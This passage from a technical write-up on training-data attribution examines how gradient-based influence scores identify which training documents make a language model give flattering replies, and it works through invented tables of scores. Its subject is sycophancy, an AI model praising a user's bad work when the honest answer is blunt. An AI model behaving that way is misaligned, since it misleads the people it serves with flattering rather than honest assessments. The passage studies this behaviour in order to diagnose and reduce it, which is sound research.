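
The denominator is the same for every document, so the shared term $\bar g\bar g^{\top}$ has no effect on the ranking, even if the documents' gradients are scaled to length one. Only $C$ affects the ranking, by shrinking directions in which the prompts differ, such as their topics. This helps remove the leftover documents about lighthouses, but the courteous questions and answers stay where they were.

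The correction is useful for an averaged measurement if $R_{\text{eval}}$ comes from control prompts. Suppose flattery and politeness are two perpendicular directions. The averaged flattery gradient is 1 along the flattery direction and 3 along the politeness direction, and the control gradients are 0 along flattery and 3 along politeness. The training gradients have a typical squared size of 1 in both directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. We ignore the prompt-specific parts.

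| Prompts used for $R_{\text{eval}}$ | Thematic document | Generic document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Flattery prompts | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Control prompts | 2 | 0.6 |

Using the flattery prompts shrinks both scores by the same factor, but using the controls shrinks only the politeness direction, so the thematic document ranks first. This method changes the scores less than subtraction does. If the control gradients were twice as long, the generic document would score 0.16 with this method and −3 with plain subtraction.

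Chang and colleagues note that any set of examples could define which directions the correction shrinks, but they tested only the evaluation prompts. They also call the choice of directions somewhat subjective. They went back to the version without $R_{\text{eval}}$ for commonsense questions, arithmetic and story-writing, because they had no principled way to decide how many directions to shrink. Anyone using a set of flattery prompts would have the same problem.

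### When the generic document is a real cause

All these remedies may hide a real cause of the flattering replies. A document that makes almost every reply more likely also makes the flattering ones more likely, but the remedies give it a score near zero.

The disagreement is about what the ranking should measure. The next table lists three invented documents. For each one, it shows how much giving the document extra weight would change the log-probability of a flattering reply and of a blunt reply to the same prompt.

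| Document | Flattering reply | Blunt reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous questions and answers | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Story of the courtier | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Staff manual that forbids criticising a customer's work | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The first column ranks documents by how much likelier they make this flattering reply, and the last by how much they change the likelihood of flattery relative to bluntness. The last ranking is narrower, but it includes the staff manual, which doesn't make the flattering reply likelier and would never appear in the first column.

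How much the narrower question leaves out depends on what else the model might have written. Suppose a half-trained model flatters 20% of the time, answers bluntly 20% of the time and gives an unusable answer the rest of the time. Training on courteous questions and answers triples the odds of both flattering and blunt answers relative to unusable ones. Each outcome is now equally likely, so flattery has risen from 20% to 33%, but the documents get no credit when flattering replies are contrasted with blunt ones. In a finished assistant that flatters half the time and is blunt the other half, the same documents would change nothing, because there are no unusable answers left to replace.

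Centring the scores of sampled answers answers neither of the two questions exactly. If the sample includes the half-trained model's unusable answers and the judge gives them a low score for flattery, documents that lead the model to give proper answers instead get some credit. They lose that credit if the analyst discards the unusable answers first, as seems natural.

This matters for results like Rosser and Lee's, where almost any assistant-like training data seemed to bring out behaviours such as validating feelings. If flattery arises in the same way, ordinary assistant conversations are its cause. A contrast with other assistant replies would remove those conversations from the list, and the documents that happened to remain at the top would look like an explanation.

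Some generic documents owe their high scores to noise. Chang and colleagues tested this by taking single extra training steps on documents and measuring the change in the target answer's probability. Scaling gradients to length one and down-weighting shared directions both penalise documents that change the model's predictions in general. The documents that replaced the penalised ones raised the answer's probability more, even though the test doesn't count side effects against a document. Scaling alone nearly doubled the average gain, from 0.35% to 0.65%. Down-weighting shared directions raised it only from 0.87% to 0.90%, which is weak evidence that the documents it penalises owe their scores to noise. The test also concerned facts, and a single fact has less to do with general fluency than a habit like flattery does, so the results may not hold for habits.

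The right choice depends on the analyst's goal. Someone cleaning a fine-tuning set wants the model to flatter less but otherwise stay the same, so a contrast is appropriate. Deleting the courteous conversations would make the assistant worse in general and might leave the balance between praise and criticism unchanged. A contrast also suits someone who wants to know why a finished model praises a bad poem instead of criticising it.

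The plain average is better for finding out why flattery appeared at a certain stage of training, especially if the model could hardly answer questions before that stage. It's also the fairer basis for paying the owners of training data, which Sindlinger and colleagues list as a use of attribution, since a page that taught the model to write good English contributed to the flattering reply even if it contributed just as much to every other reply.

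An analyst can list the plain average and the contrast with control prompts side by side with little extra computation, since the contrast already requires the plain average. A document that scores 3 on the plain average and 0 on the contrast is a candidate cause of the model's replies in general, while one that scores 1 on both is a candidate for the flattery in particular.
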